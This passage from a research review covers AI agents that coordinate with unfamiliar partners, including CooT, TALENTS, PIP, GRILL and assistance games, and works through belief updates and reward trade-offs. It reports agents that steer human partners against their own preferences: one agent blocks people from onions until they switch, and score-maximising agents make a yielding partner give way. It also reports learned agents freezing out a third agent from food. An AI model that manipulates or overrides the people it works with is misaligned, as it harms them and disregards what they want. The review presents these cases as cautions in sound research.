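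The paper illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, the sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. The receiver either guesses the number, for 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, or passes for 0 points. Either way, it then learns the true number. Each trained pair has its own code, so a new receiver has to learn the sender's code from earlier rounds. Random guesses lose half a point per round on average, so a receiver that can't yet use the earlier rounds does best by always passing, and may never discover that guessing can earn points. With a small pool of senders, an ordinary ego agent did about as well as one with an explicit method for identifying the sender. As the pool grew, the ordinary agent fell behind.

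### Updating a belief from a few moves

One way to identify a partner is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each type of partner, and update it after every move. Bayes' rule gives the new belief in type i as

b′(i) = b(i) p(move | i) / Σⱼ b(j) p(move | j)

Types that were likely to make the observed move gain probability, and the others lose it.

Suppose that 80% of partners play for the score and cook onions, while 20% prefer tomatoes. The agent watches what its partner fetches, and each type fetches items with these probabilities:

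| | Onion | Tomato | Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays for the score | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Prefers tomatoes | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The partner fetches a dish, then a tomato, then another tomato. The dish leaves the belief that the partner prefers tomatoes at 20%, because both types are equally likely to fetch one. The first tomato raises it to

(0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.80

and the second raises it to 98%. In the matrix used earlier, where cooking onion together earns 10 points and cooking tomato together earns 6, the agent should switch to tomato once this belief passes 62.5%. A single tomato is enough.

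This rule responds slowly if the partner changes its mind, because each onion in this example cancels one tomato. If the partner has fetched ten tomatoes and then wants onion soup, it has to fetch ten onions before the agent stops cooking tomato.

### The Coordination Transformer

*CooT* doesn't calculate a belief. Its agent, the Coordination Transformer, learns to respond to a partner directly from records of past games. A transformer is the type of neural network used in language models, and it can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without further training. The researchers train it as follows:

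1. Draw hidden rewards from weighted events, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), and train each behaviour-preferring partner together with its best response. Keep 36 pairs, chosen so that the best responses differ.
2. Record each pair's games. Five games by the same pair form a context, C.
3. Give the network a context and a separate game situation, s, and train it to predict â, the action that this pair's best response would take in that situation.

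The network minimises the loss

L = −log p(â | s, C)

which is zero when it gives the correct action a probability of 1. If one partner avoids dishes and another avoids onions, their best responses may take different actions in the same situation, so the network needs the context to predict the right one. The situation doesn't follow on from the games in the context, which prevents the network from succeeding by simply continuing a sequence.

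When CooT meets a new partner, its context is empty. It adds a record of each game and keeps only the five most recent. The network's weights never change. Each record contains the states, CooT's own actions and the rewards, so the partner's habits appear only in how the kitchen changes. The first few records also show the partner with an agent that hasn't yet adapted, unlike the training records, which show each partner with its ideal teammate.

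The researchers tested CooT with 10 or 15 unseen partners in each kitchen, for 50 consecutive games of 200 steps. These partners were also behaviour-preferring. The table gives Best Response Proximity, where a score of 1 would match the partner's best response. The imitation agent copies the same best responses as CooT but remembers only the current game.

| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | Imitation with memory of one game |
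|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Coordination Ring with five kinds of soup | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Bothway Coordination | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

CooT and HSP trained with the same kind of partner pool, so better training partners do not explain CooT's lead. According to the paper's main text, all 36 of CooT's partners were HSP partners, but according to an appendix, 21 came from HSP and 15 from maximum-entropy training. However, about two-thirds of the lead comes from the Bothway Coordination kitchen, where the imitation agent did almost as well as CooT without any record of earlier games. Copying good players seems to matter more there than knowing the partner.

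The better evidence that CooT infers a partner's preferences comes from the version of Coordination Ring with five kinds of soup. It is the only one of these kitchens with tomatoes, and partners can differ over what to cook. CooT scored twice as much there as the imitation agent. In football, CooT averaged 2.50 goals per game, compared with 1.97 for simple imitation and 1.46 for HSP, although its results varied a lot between training runs. CooT also did well in a small study with people.

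### How quickly CooT adapts

In the ordinary Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 29.6 points in its first game with a new partner and 41.1 over the first ten. In Counter Circuit, the average rose only from 21.3 to 22.7, so the record of earlier games added little there.

In another test, the partner changed without warning. One partner disliked standing still, one liked it, and one avoided picking up dishes. After a switch, CooT needed one to six games, 3.67 on average, to score as well as it normally did with the new partner. Part of this delay may occur because the old partner's games stay in the context until five new ones have replaced them. Recovery took about 730 steps on average, nearly twice the length of a standard 400-step test game. That is too slow for someone who plays with the agent only once, though fast enough for someone who cooks with it every day.

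In Coordination Ring, CooT scored higher with a context of five games (41.1 points) than with one (33.9) or seven (36.0). The researchers suggest that older games become misleading as the two players adjust to each other. However, the drop in score from five games to seven is not much larger than the usual variation between training runs.

Two other methods compress the recent games into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for the agent to use. One adds the embedding to HSP. The other, adapted from a method called PACE, also trains a classifier to identify which training partner the current one resembles. The two methods averaged 0.29 and 0.24 in Best Response Proximity, well below plain HSP. The researchers suggest that the embedding preserves every detail of a game equally instead of prioritizing those that matter for coordination, and that it can be misleading when the partner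 is unfamiliar. They tried several settings for the first method, but none consistently improved on plain HSP.

### Clusters of strategies

Compression has worked better in other designs, so the poor results may come from how these two methods learned their embeddings. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, which first trains a generative model on recorded games, much as GAMMA does. It then sorts the model's compressed descriptions of players into clusters, each representing a type of strategy. The ego agent trains with partners generated from each cluster and receives the cluster's label, so it can learn a separate response to each type.

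With a new partner, nobody supplies the label. TALENTS has every cluster predict the partner's next move and then adjusts the clusters' weights according to how well they did. If there are K clusters and wᵢ is the weight of cluster i, the update has two steps:

vᵢ = wᵢ p(move | i)^η / Σⱼ wⱼ p(move | j)^η

wᵢ′ = (1 − α) vᵢ + α / K

When η is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step returns a small share of the weight to every cluster, in case the partner has changed strategy. The agent then responds to the cluster with the highest weight.

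In the example with onions and tomatoes, if α is 0.1, the belief that the partner prefers tomatoes never rises above 95%, however many it fetches. One onion then cuts the belief to 52%, and a second cuts it to 11%. Without the second step, it would take ten onions to cancel ten tomatoes. The researchers tested the second step by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version without the second step failed to recognise the new partner and scored less in the second half.

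Over a long game, this update rule also provably predicts the partner's moves nearly as well, on average, as the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, as long as the partner switches only occasionally. This guarantee does not extend to the score, because a cluster may predict a partner's moves fairly well and still lead to the wrong response.

The researchers tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. They trained it on three partner pools and paired it with 12 unseen behaviour-preferring partners. The table compares its average score with that of a single best-response agent, which was trained on the same pool but receives no label.

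| Training pool | Open kitchen: TALENTS | Open kitchen: single best response | Ring kitchen: TALENTS | Ring kitchen: single best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 710 | 427 | 596 | 289 |
| Maximum entropy | 721 | 437 | 568 | 336 |
| Behaviour-preferring | 842 | 470 | 648 | 640 |

In the open kitchen, TALENTS scored far higher than the single best response with every pool. In the ring kitchen, the two methods were almost equal once the pool contained behaviour-preferring partners, so practice with varied rewards helped about as much there as explicit inference. TALENTS did worse in Forced Coordination, where neither player can finish a dish alone, scoring 57 with the behaviour-preferring pool compared with 79 for the single best response. The researchers suggest that TALENTS spent too much of its training with partners that contributed little.

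In a study, 119 people each played in one of three kitchens with three agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than GAMMA and the single best response. Participants also trusted it more than the single best response and found it more fluent to work with. Their pay included a performance bonus, so they had a reason to play for the score.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* groups partners by whether they work well together instead of by how they act. If J(A, B) is the score when a player from pair A teams up with one from pair B, the similarity of the two pairs is

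s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

If two pairs each score 200 on their own but 50 after exchanging players, their similarity is 0.25. The method trains a separate specialist for each group. During play, one network per group and a general network trained on all the groups predict the partner's next goal, such as picking up an onion. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far.

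This agent matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens with a full view, and in all seven with a restricted view. Its groups are based on who can work with whom, so two partners with different preferences may share a group if the same teammate suits both. These groups are enough for an agent that only needs to coordinate, but it could not infer from them what its partner wants.

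### When the partner is out of sight

In many settings the agent can't watch its partner all the time. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* restricts each player's view to a small window around itself. Its method, PIP, trains a separate part of the agent's network to answer three questions from what the agent has seen so far:

- where the partner is now and where it will be over the next 20 steps
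- what it will do in the next few steps
- what it tends to do over the rest of the game.

The simulator supplies the correct answers during training, but afterwards the agent has only its own observations. The researchers acknowledge that such answers would be hard to obtain outside a simulator.

PIP also improves the generated partners used in training. Two players with different habits can look alike if the model receives only part of what they do. The researchers therefore train one generative model on both players' combined views, and use it to train a second model that receives only one player's view.

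PIP's tests used the burrito-making kitchens developed for TALENTS and 12 behaviour-preferring partners. In the open kitchen, PIP averaged 249.0 points, and the next best method, GOAT, averaged 165.5. GOAT is a variant of GAMMA that searches for generated partners the ego agent works with badly. The improved generative model on its own raised GAMMA's score from 163.3 to 181.6, and adding the predictions brought it to PIP's 249.0. Merely training GAMMA to predict the partner's action and position lowered its score to 88.7, so the gain depends on how the agent learns and uses the predictions.

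PIP scored 256.2 and GAMMA 143.3 when the researchers trained and tested the agents with a full view of the open kitchen, so finding a hidden partner can't be the whole explanation for PIP's advantage. PIP's generative model learned only from maximum-entropy partners, which all pursue the environment reward, yet the agent did well with partners that had extra preferences. Those preferences were added to the environment reward, so every test partner still had a reason to deliver burritos.

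In the human study, 66 people played a two-minute game with each of PIP, GOAT and GAMMA, in random order and without knowing which was which. They averaged 476.0 points with PIP, 370.4 with GOAT and 355.7 with GAMMA, and 48 of them ranked PIP first. They also rated PIP more predictable and more adaptable than the other two. The study shows that predicting a partner's movements helps with real people, but it did not measure what the participants wanted from the game. PIP predicts what its partner will do, which is enough to keep out of the way or have a plate ready, but it does not represent why the partner does it.

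### Language-model agents that know but do not act

An agent can identify what its partner is doing and still fail to respond. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that use a language model to choose among skills such as chopping or washing plates. Each skill takes many steps, so an agent on its way to wash plates may carry on even after its partner starts washing them.

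Their system keeps a belief over the partner's current skill and updates it by Bayes' rule, as in the tomato example. To estimate how likely each move is, it asks what its own movement program would do if it were carrying out that skill. The starting belief depends on what the partner has done so far. With four possible skills, it is

(times the partner has used this skill + 1) / (skills completed so far + 4)

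If a partner has washed plates in four of its six completed tasks, the agent's starting belief that it will wash plates next is 5/10, or 50%. This is a simple estimate of the partner's preferences, although the agent uses it only to predict the partner's next task.

Before each update, the system checks how likely the partner's latest moves are under its current estimate of the partner's preferences. If they are very unlikely, it stops the agent's current skill and requests a new plan from the language model. It does this only when the estimate has been stable and confident, so that one odd move doesn't interrupt the agent.

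Goel and colleagues compared this system with ProAgent, a language-model agent that does not interrupt itself in this way. In the open kitchen, the two identified the partner's skill about equally well, at 79% and 78%. Even when its estimate was correct, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new system. With one group of partners, the new system averaged 1,533 points and replanned twice per game. An agent that replanned every ten steps averaged 1,490 points with 43 replans, and one that used a second language model to decide when to replan averaged 1,480 with 119.

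Agents trained by reinforcement learning still did better overall. TALENTS or GAMMA scored higher than the language-model system in seven of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, sometimes by a wide margin. Goel and colleagues attribute this to weak planning by the language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Much stronger models are now available, so the gap may have narrowed. Goel and colleagues did not test the system with people, and they wrote its list of skills by hand.

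### Preferences outside the training family

These methods can only recognise what their training prepared them for. In the tomato example, suppose the partner wants to cover the counters with plates and fetches only dishes. Both types on the agent's list fetch a dish 15% of the time, so the agent's belief that the partner plays for the score stays at 80%, however many dishes the partner fetches. The agent could notice that five dishes in a row are extremely unlikely for either type, but Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list, even when neither fits.

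*CooT* explicitly assumes that the event-based rewards used in training can describe the partners met after deployment. Its test partners were new and acted quite differently from the training partners, but their rewards came from the same lists of events. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* says that TALENTS can only truly generalise to partners that behave like those in its training data. Training with more varied partners can widen the range of partners an agent can work with. Cutting CooT's training partners from 36 to 12 lowered its score in Coordination Ring by 24%.

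As in HSP, the trained agents in these studies learn to help a partner only when doing so earns environment reward, so correct inference can even lead them to stop helping. In the matrix, suppose the agent could also make onion soup alone for 7 points, whatever its partner did. At the start, the agent estimates an 80% chance that its partner will cook onions, so it should cooperate, which is worth 8 points on average. After two tomatoes, the estimated chance that its partner wants tomato soup is 98%. Helping is then worth about 5.9 points, so the agent should make onion soup alone instead. For the agent to use what it inferred to satisfy its partner's preference, its objective would have to include the partner's own reward.

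## Partners whose goals only partly overlap with the agent's

The methods described so far all give the agent and its partner a shared task, even if the partner has odd preferences about how to do it. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) question this assumption. People in the same place often want different things, so an agent should first work out whether cooperation is worthwhile. For example, it makes sense to share a ride with a friend going to the same destination, but not with one going the opposite way. Ad hoc teamwork allows for different rewards, but they note that almost all research on it gives every player the same one.

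### Which goals are worth pursuing

Taylor-Davies and colleagues describe what a player wants as a set of goals. A goal is an event, such as collecting an apple, with a fixed reward. Players who have the goal earn that reward when they achieve it, and other players earn nothing for it. Let G(ego) be the ego agent's goals, G(team) the goals that at least one teammate has, and G(solo) the goals that a player can reach alone. The goals worth pursuing are

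G\* = G(ego) ∩ ( G(team) ∪ G(solo) )

The agent must have the goal, and either a teammate must share it or the agent must be able to reach it alone.

In one of their test games, two players collect apples, oranges and plums. Each fruit has a level, and players can collect it only if their levels add up to at least that number. Both players are at level 1, so either can collect a level 1 fruit alone, but a level 2 fruit takes both. Suppose the ego agent wants apples and oranges of either level.

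| Teammate wants | Overlap | Worth pursuing | Wanted but out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples and oranges | Full | All apples and oranges | Nothing |
| Oranges and plums | Partial | Level 1 apples, all oranges | Level 2 apples |
| Plums only | None | Level 1 apples and oranges | Level 2 apples and oranges |

The agent can make three mistakes: pursuing fruit that isn't among its goals, waiting beside a level 2 apple for help that never comes, and collecting a level 1 orange when its teammate would have helped with a level 2 one. The last mistake lowers the agent's reward because joint goals always carry a higher reward than solo goals in this setting.

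This description leaves out two common situations. It assumes that a teammate never helps with a goal it doesn't share, so players can't trade help with an apple now for help with a plum later. It also gives each goal the same reward for every player who has it, so two players can't both want apples and oranges but disagree about which matters more. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) argues that such disagreements are an important obstacle to cooperation. Players may all prefer some agreement to none but follow different principles for choosing among the agreements that would benefit everyone. This problem does not arise in purely cooperative games, so training with a shared reward gives an agent no practice in handling it.

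### Learning what to want separately from how to get it

Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, learns how to collect an apple separately from when to go for one, because the best way to collect an apple is the same for every player, while the decision to go for one depends on what both players want.

In the first stage, GRILL learns by imitation how to reach each goal. The researchers record simple scripted agents and cut the recordings into short pieces, each showing the pursuit of one goal. An encoder reads each piece and gives it a label, g, from a fixed list. One decoder uses the label to predict each action, and another uses it to predict the final observation from the first. Training minimises

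λLₐ + (1 − λ)Lₒ, where Lₐ = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | oₜ, g)

Here aₜ and oₜ are the action and observation at step t, Lₒ is the squared error in predicting the final observation, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The network is not given the goals, but it can predict well only if its labels distinguish, for example, walking to an apple from walking to a plum. The researchers then keep only the action decoder, which turns a label into movements.

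In the second stage, the agent learns by reinforcement learning which label to choose in each situation. It sees its teammate's list of goals with random noise added. A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions and uses what it learns when choosing a goal.

### How well GRILL chooses

The researchers tested GRILL in the fruit game and in a simpler reaching game. In the reaching game, each of four corner tiles is worth either 1 point or nothing to a given player, and players score at a corner only if both go there. A player who goes to the centre tile alone gets 0.2 points. Players cannot leave a tile once they reach it. If the teammate will join the agent with probability p at a corner worth 1 point to the agent, going there earns the agent p points on average, so it should choose the centre only when p is below 0.2. Training therefore pushes an agent that is unsure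 of its teammate towards the corners.

When the players' goals overlapped fully or partly, all the methods scored close to a program that was given everyone's goals. With no overlap, they all scored considerably worse because their agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them. An agent trained by plain reinforcement learning chose the correct tile less than 30% of the time.

GRILL had a much larger advantage in the fruit game. It pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time in all three cases and never went for fruit outside its own goals, while the other methods sometimes did. However, an agent that never cooperated could score 100% on this measure, since a level 1 fruit that is one of the agent's goals is always worth pursuing. GRILL cooperated too little when goals overlapped, and slightly less than the other methods. But its behaviour changed more than theirs between full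 overlap and no overlap, which is better evidence that it adapts.

The comparison also doesn't show that separating the two kinds of learning is what helped. GRILL started with recordings of agents that could already collect fruit, whereas the other methods had to learn this by trial and error. The researchers counted the recorded steps towards GRILL's training budget, but steps of competent play probably teach more than the same number of early, clumsy ones.

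Predicting the teammate's actions helped more when the cue was less reliable. In the fruit game, GRILL-M's average return was 5.5% higher than GRILL's when the noise had a variance of 0.05, a level at which rounding a single reading to "wants it" or "doesn't" would be wrong about 1% of the time. With a variance of 1, the error rate would be about 31%, and GRILL-M's advantage grew to 95.2%. Without any cue, its advantage was 142.6%. This last condition is closest to meeting a stranger, because people seldom display their goals. All the tests used a single simulated teammate in full view.

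### Randomising how much players care about each other

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly may gain by helping with a goal it doesn't share, provided the partner helps in return. Baker (2020) tries to teach agents when to do this in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. Baker argues that training agents only to cooperate is unsafe, because they would never see uncooperative behaviour in training and could respond unpredictably when they met it, for example when working with two people whose aims conflict.

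The method changes how much players care about each other in every training game. If rⱼ is the number of points that player j earns, player i learns from the reward

Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where the weights Tᵢⱼ are random and add up to 1 for each player. Each player sees only a noisy version of the weights, with its own random level of noise.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect. In Baker's version, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other loses 2. Suppose a player gives weight w to its partner's points and 1 − w to its own. With a cooperating partner, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 4 − 6w. With a defecting partner, cooperating is worth 6w − 2 and defecting is worth 0. In a single round, the player therefore does better by cooperating whenever w is above one third, whatever its partner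 does. In training, only some partners have a reason to cooperate, and the agent has to find out which ones from their behaviour.

Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where each player is rewarded only for its own points. Ordinary selfish agents learned to defect every time. Agents trained with random weights cooperated with one another but defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

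This result depended on the players having different information. When both received the same noisy weights, they ended up always defecting. When their readings differed but were equally noisy, they learned to cooperate, though they often kept cooperating with a program that always defected. Baker also found it important to include earlier versions of the agents among the training partners.

In a harder game called Oasis, three agents try to survive on enough food for two. Agents trained with random weights died less often than selfish ones, but a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. Two agents had formed a team and mostly kept the third away from the food. Learning to cooperate with some players can therefore make things worse for another.

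### Varied rewards are not enough for reciprocity

Baker's agents learned alongside partners that were also learning. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead used frozen partners, as in most of the methods described earlier. They trained partners ranging from competitive to altruistic by giving each a reward of

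r cos θ + r′ sin θ

where r is the partner's own points and r′ is the other player's. An angle θ of 0° makes a partner selfish, while 75° makes it care mostly about the other player. They then trained a selfish agent against the frozen partners.

In a stag hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and defect against the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect against everyone. Each frozen partner either cooperated or defected regardless of what the agent did, so the agent lost nothing by defecting. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score with unfamiliar partners in the stag hunt was 0.876, compared with 0.856 for an agent trained with selfish partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 0.738, compared with 0.777 for the other agent. Varied rewards therefore helped slightly when matching the partner brought an immediate benefit, but the agent did not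 learn reciprocity because none of its partners reciprocated.

Agents may learn reciprocity from partners that react to their actions, even if the partners' rewards do not vary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), selfish agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program cooperated with randomly set probabilities that depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The agents learned to cooperate with each other over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They learned to defect if they trained only with another learning agent, or if the researchers told them whom they were facing.

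Weis and colleagues attribute this to exploitation. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game can be exploited by a partner that rewards its cooperation just enough to sustain it while taking the larger share. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Varied behaviour and uncertainty about the partner were together enough to produce cooperation, even though no agent in the experiment was rewarded for another's points.

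### Learning to join a population

How much can an agent achieve with a partner that adapts to it and has private goals? Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning method works with every such partner. They illustrate the difficulty with a repeated game between Alice and Bob, in which Alice earns these points:

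| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays 1 until Alice plays 2, then punishes her by playing 3 forever. Another plays 2 until Alice plays 1, then does the same. Alice could average 2 points with either of them if she knew which one she faced. But her first move may trigger the punishment, so the best she can guarantee by choosing at random is 1.5. The paper's main theorem shows that ruling out permanent punishment doesn't solve the problem, because a partner can also take longer and longer to settle down after each change in Alice's behaviour.

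Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, assume that the people an agent will meet have private payoffs and play the same game for T rounds.

- **Consistency:** whoever the partner is, a player almost always averages within ε points per round of what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.
- **Compatibility:** when two members of the population meet, both almost always average within ε of their payoffs in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

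"Almost always" means with probability at least 1 − δ. Compatibility can be a low standard. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so two players who defect in every round count as compatible.

Loftin and colleagues judge the agent by its partner's payoff. Their measure, altruistic regret, is how far that payoff falls below what the partner would get in whichever of these equilibria is worst for the partner.

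The two assumptions are not enough for an agent that knows nothing else about the population, because its members may recognise one another by an arbitrary handshake. Suppose that the handshake lasts k rounds and each player has N actions, which gives N²ᵏ possible openings. If the agent has seen M of them, it can fail with probability

(1 − 1/Nᵏ)(1 − M/N²ᵏ)

If each of the two players has two actions and the handshake lasts five rounds, there are 1,024 possible openings. An agent that has seen half of them fails about 48% of the time, and in the worst case its partner then gets nothing for the rest of the game.

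The agent could try to copy members of the population for the whole game, but even small differences from human behaviour can change how people respond. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that keeps allocating work unfairly. Staff stop mentioning their personal constraints, and the assistant never learns to ask because its recordings of people working together did not include this situation.

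Loftin and colleagues propose copying people only for the first τ rounds, long enough to get through the handshake and establish a good way of playing. The agent then commits to a fixed strategy based on those rounds. For example, if the players spent half the opening both cooking onion and half both cooking tomato, the agent picks one of the two at random and cooks it from then on. A consistent partner will adapt, and its expected payoff will be nearly as high as before. With K recorded games and |Θ| possible types of player, the average altruistic regret per round is at most

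2δ + δ(K) + (2(T − τ)/T + 1)ε

where δ(K) is the smaller of τ and N²⁽τ⁺¹⁾ |Θ| τ² log(K) / K.

The data needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the length of the opening, τ, rather than the length of the whole game. This greatly reduces the requirement, but with two actions, two types of player and a five-round opening, bringing δ(K) down to 0.1 still takes about 36 million recorded games. This figure is an upper bound, so an agent might need far fewer.

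The method also assumes that each recording includes the players' private types, which are their hidden rewards. Recordings of people in a kitchen lack this information. The theory therefore shows how an agent could use known preferences to cooperate with a new person, but not how a developer would discover those preferences.

### Different versions of the same game

Partners can also appear to have different goals when they disagree only about the facts. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) study players who share one reward but see different, inaccurate versions of it. In their lever game, two players earn a lever's value if both pull it and lose 2 points if they choose differently. Suppose the three levers are worth 7, 5 and 4. One player sees these values, but the other sees 4, 8 and 5. If each pulls the lever that looks best, they choose differently,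 although both would prefer the first lever if they knew the true values.

Anwar and colleagues show that existing methods for zero-shot coordination can handle players who each have their own imperfect version of the game. The true game becomes part of the hidden state, and each player treats its own version as a clue to it. The players must know which games are possible and how the errors arise, although agents in a lever game still coordinated well when they knew only roughly how accurate their partner's information was.

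Agents trained with a single level of noise coordinated only as well as two players who both had the less accurate information. Agents trained with many levels of noise did better when the game lasted 16 rounds. A player with very noisy information could follow one who saw the true values, and the pair scored about as well as two fully informed players. Training with many levels gave no advantage in a one-round game, where there was no time to learn from the other player's choice.

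Following a partner works well when the partner knows more about a shared reward, but it can be harmful when the partner has a different goal. Training only on noisy versions of a shared reward does not prepare an agent for the second case. The benefit also depended on how both players were trained. Pairing an agent trained with many noise levels with one trained on a single level brought little improvement, which is a problem for a developer who can train only one of the two.

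## Whose reward the agent should maximise

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) varies the partners' reward functions, but its ego agent still maximises the environment reward. Yu and colleagues nevertheless took feedback from human players as "the fundamental metric" for their agents, because a person who pursues a different goal may score poorly even with a helpful agent. The environment reward and human feedback can conflict when the agent is able to change what its partner does.

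### A partner who gives way

In the onion and tomato matrix, the agent and its partner earn 10 points if both cook onion, 6 if both cook tomato, and nothing if they mix the two. Suppose the partner values a tomato soup at 1 and any other result at 0. A stubborn partner cooks tomato whatever the agent does. A more accommodating partner switches to onion if the agent keeps cooking it, since they find an onion soup no worse than a mixed one.

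| Agent's choice | Score with a stubborn partner | Stubborn partner's own reward | Score with a partner who gives way | Own reward of the partner who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tomato | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

With the stubborn partner, tomato is the best choice under both rewards, so the developer doesn't have to decide whose reward counts. With the partner who gives way, onion is the best choice under the environment reward, but tomato is the best choice under the partner's reward.

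Insisting on onions loses points while the partner holds out. If the pair has time for n soups and spoils the first k before the partner gives way, insisting earns 10(n − k) points and cooking tomato from the start earns 6n. Insisting therefore earns more whenever k is less than 0.4n. In a game of ten soups, an agent that maximises the score would insist even if this spoiled the first three.

A developer could compromise by having the agent maximise R + λU, where R is the environment reward and U is the partner's reward. With the partner who gives way, onion is worth 10 and tomato 6 + λ, so the agent cooks tomato if λ is above 4. Nothing in the kitchen determines the right value of λ, and the developer can't infer it by watching the partner, because choices alone do not show how strong a preference is.

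Agents can learn to influence what their human partners do. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent entirely on recorded Overcooked games between pairs of people. Soups made only of tomatoes earned double the reward. In the recorded games, the player in the agent's role knew this, while the other player knew only that some information was missing. The agent learned to estimate its partner's current strategy from recent moves and to act on that estimate. When a person headed for the onions, the agent blocked the way until they turned to tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

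Ten people played with the trained agents. Teams with the agent that estimated its partner's strategy earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and more overall than teams with agents that did not. To check whether the people had changed how they played, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions. With this partner, which no agent could influence, all the agents scored about the same.

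A person who hadn't known about the bonus might have been glad of the push towards tomatoes. But the agent would also have blocked someone who simply liked onions, because it estimated people's actions but not their preferences. Hong and colleagues warn that influencing people under the wrong objective can harm them, citing recommender systems that waste people's time. They argue that agents need to be properly uncertain about human preferences.

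### The assistance game

An assistance game builds in this uncertainty. It has two players, a human and an assistant, who share one reward. The reward depends on parameters θ that describe what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the assistant knows only how likely each possible θ is. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game, both players try to maximise

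E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ) ]

where aₜ is the assistant's action and bₜ the human's. The human chooses actions based on the state and θ. The assistant can use only the history of states and actions so far, so it has to infer θ from what the human does. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016, the second of which called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The hidden-utility game has two rewards, and the agent maximises the one it knows. In an assistance game, the only reward is the human's, which the agent doesn't know, so a designer's score counts only if the human cares about it.

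The matrix shows how this changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose that the partner will give way, so the agent's choice decides which soup the pair makes. The partner either plays for the score, and values onion soup at 10 and tomato soup at 6, or prefers tomatoes, and values tomato soup at 10 and onion soup at 0. If the agent believes with probability q that its partner prefers tomatoes, the two choices are worth

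onion: 10(1 − q)

tomato: 6(1 − q) + 10q = 6 + 4q

The assistant should cook tomato when q is above 2/7 (about 29%). An agent that maximises the environment reward cooks onion at every value of q.

The assistant also has a reason to find out what its partner wants. When q is 20%, its best choice is onion, which is worth 8 on average. If it knew the partner's preference, it could always make that person's favourite soup, which is worth 10. So it should be willing to give up almost 2 points to learn the preference, for example by waiting to see what the partner picks up. The score-maximising agent gains nothing from learning it, because it would cook onions either way.

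These numbers depend on a judgement about how much different people's satisfaction counts. The example assumes a favourite soup is worth 10 to everyone. If tomato soup were worth only 1 to the person who prefers it, the assistant should cook tomato only when q is above 80%. The developer still has to put the possible rewards on a common scale, so the assistance game does not remove the problem of choosing λ.

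### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. The space has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

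Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a simulated human that imitated recorded play. The first version of the assistant did not help at all. If the assistant thinks a block has probability p of being correct, placing it earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average, which is negative until p is above one half. An assistant that has only begun to learn is usually wrong, so it learns to build little or nothing. Its reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it harder to tell whether its own were useful.

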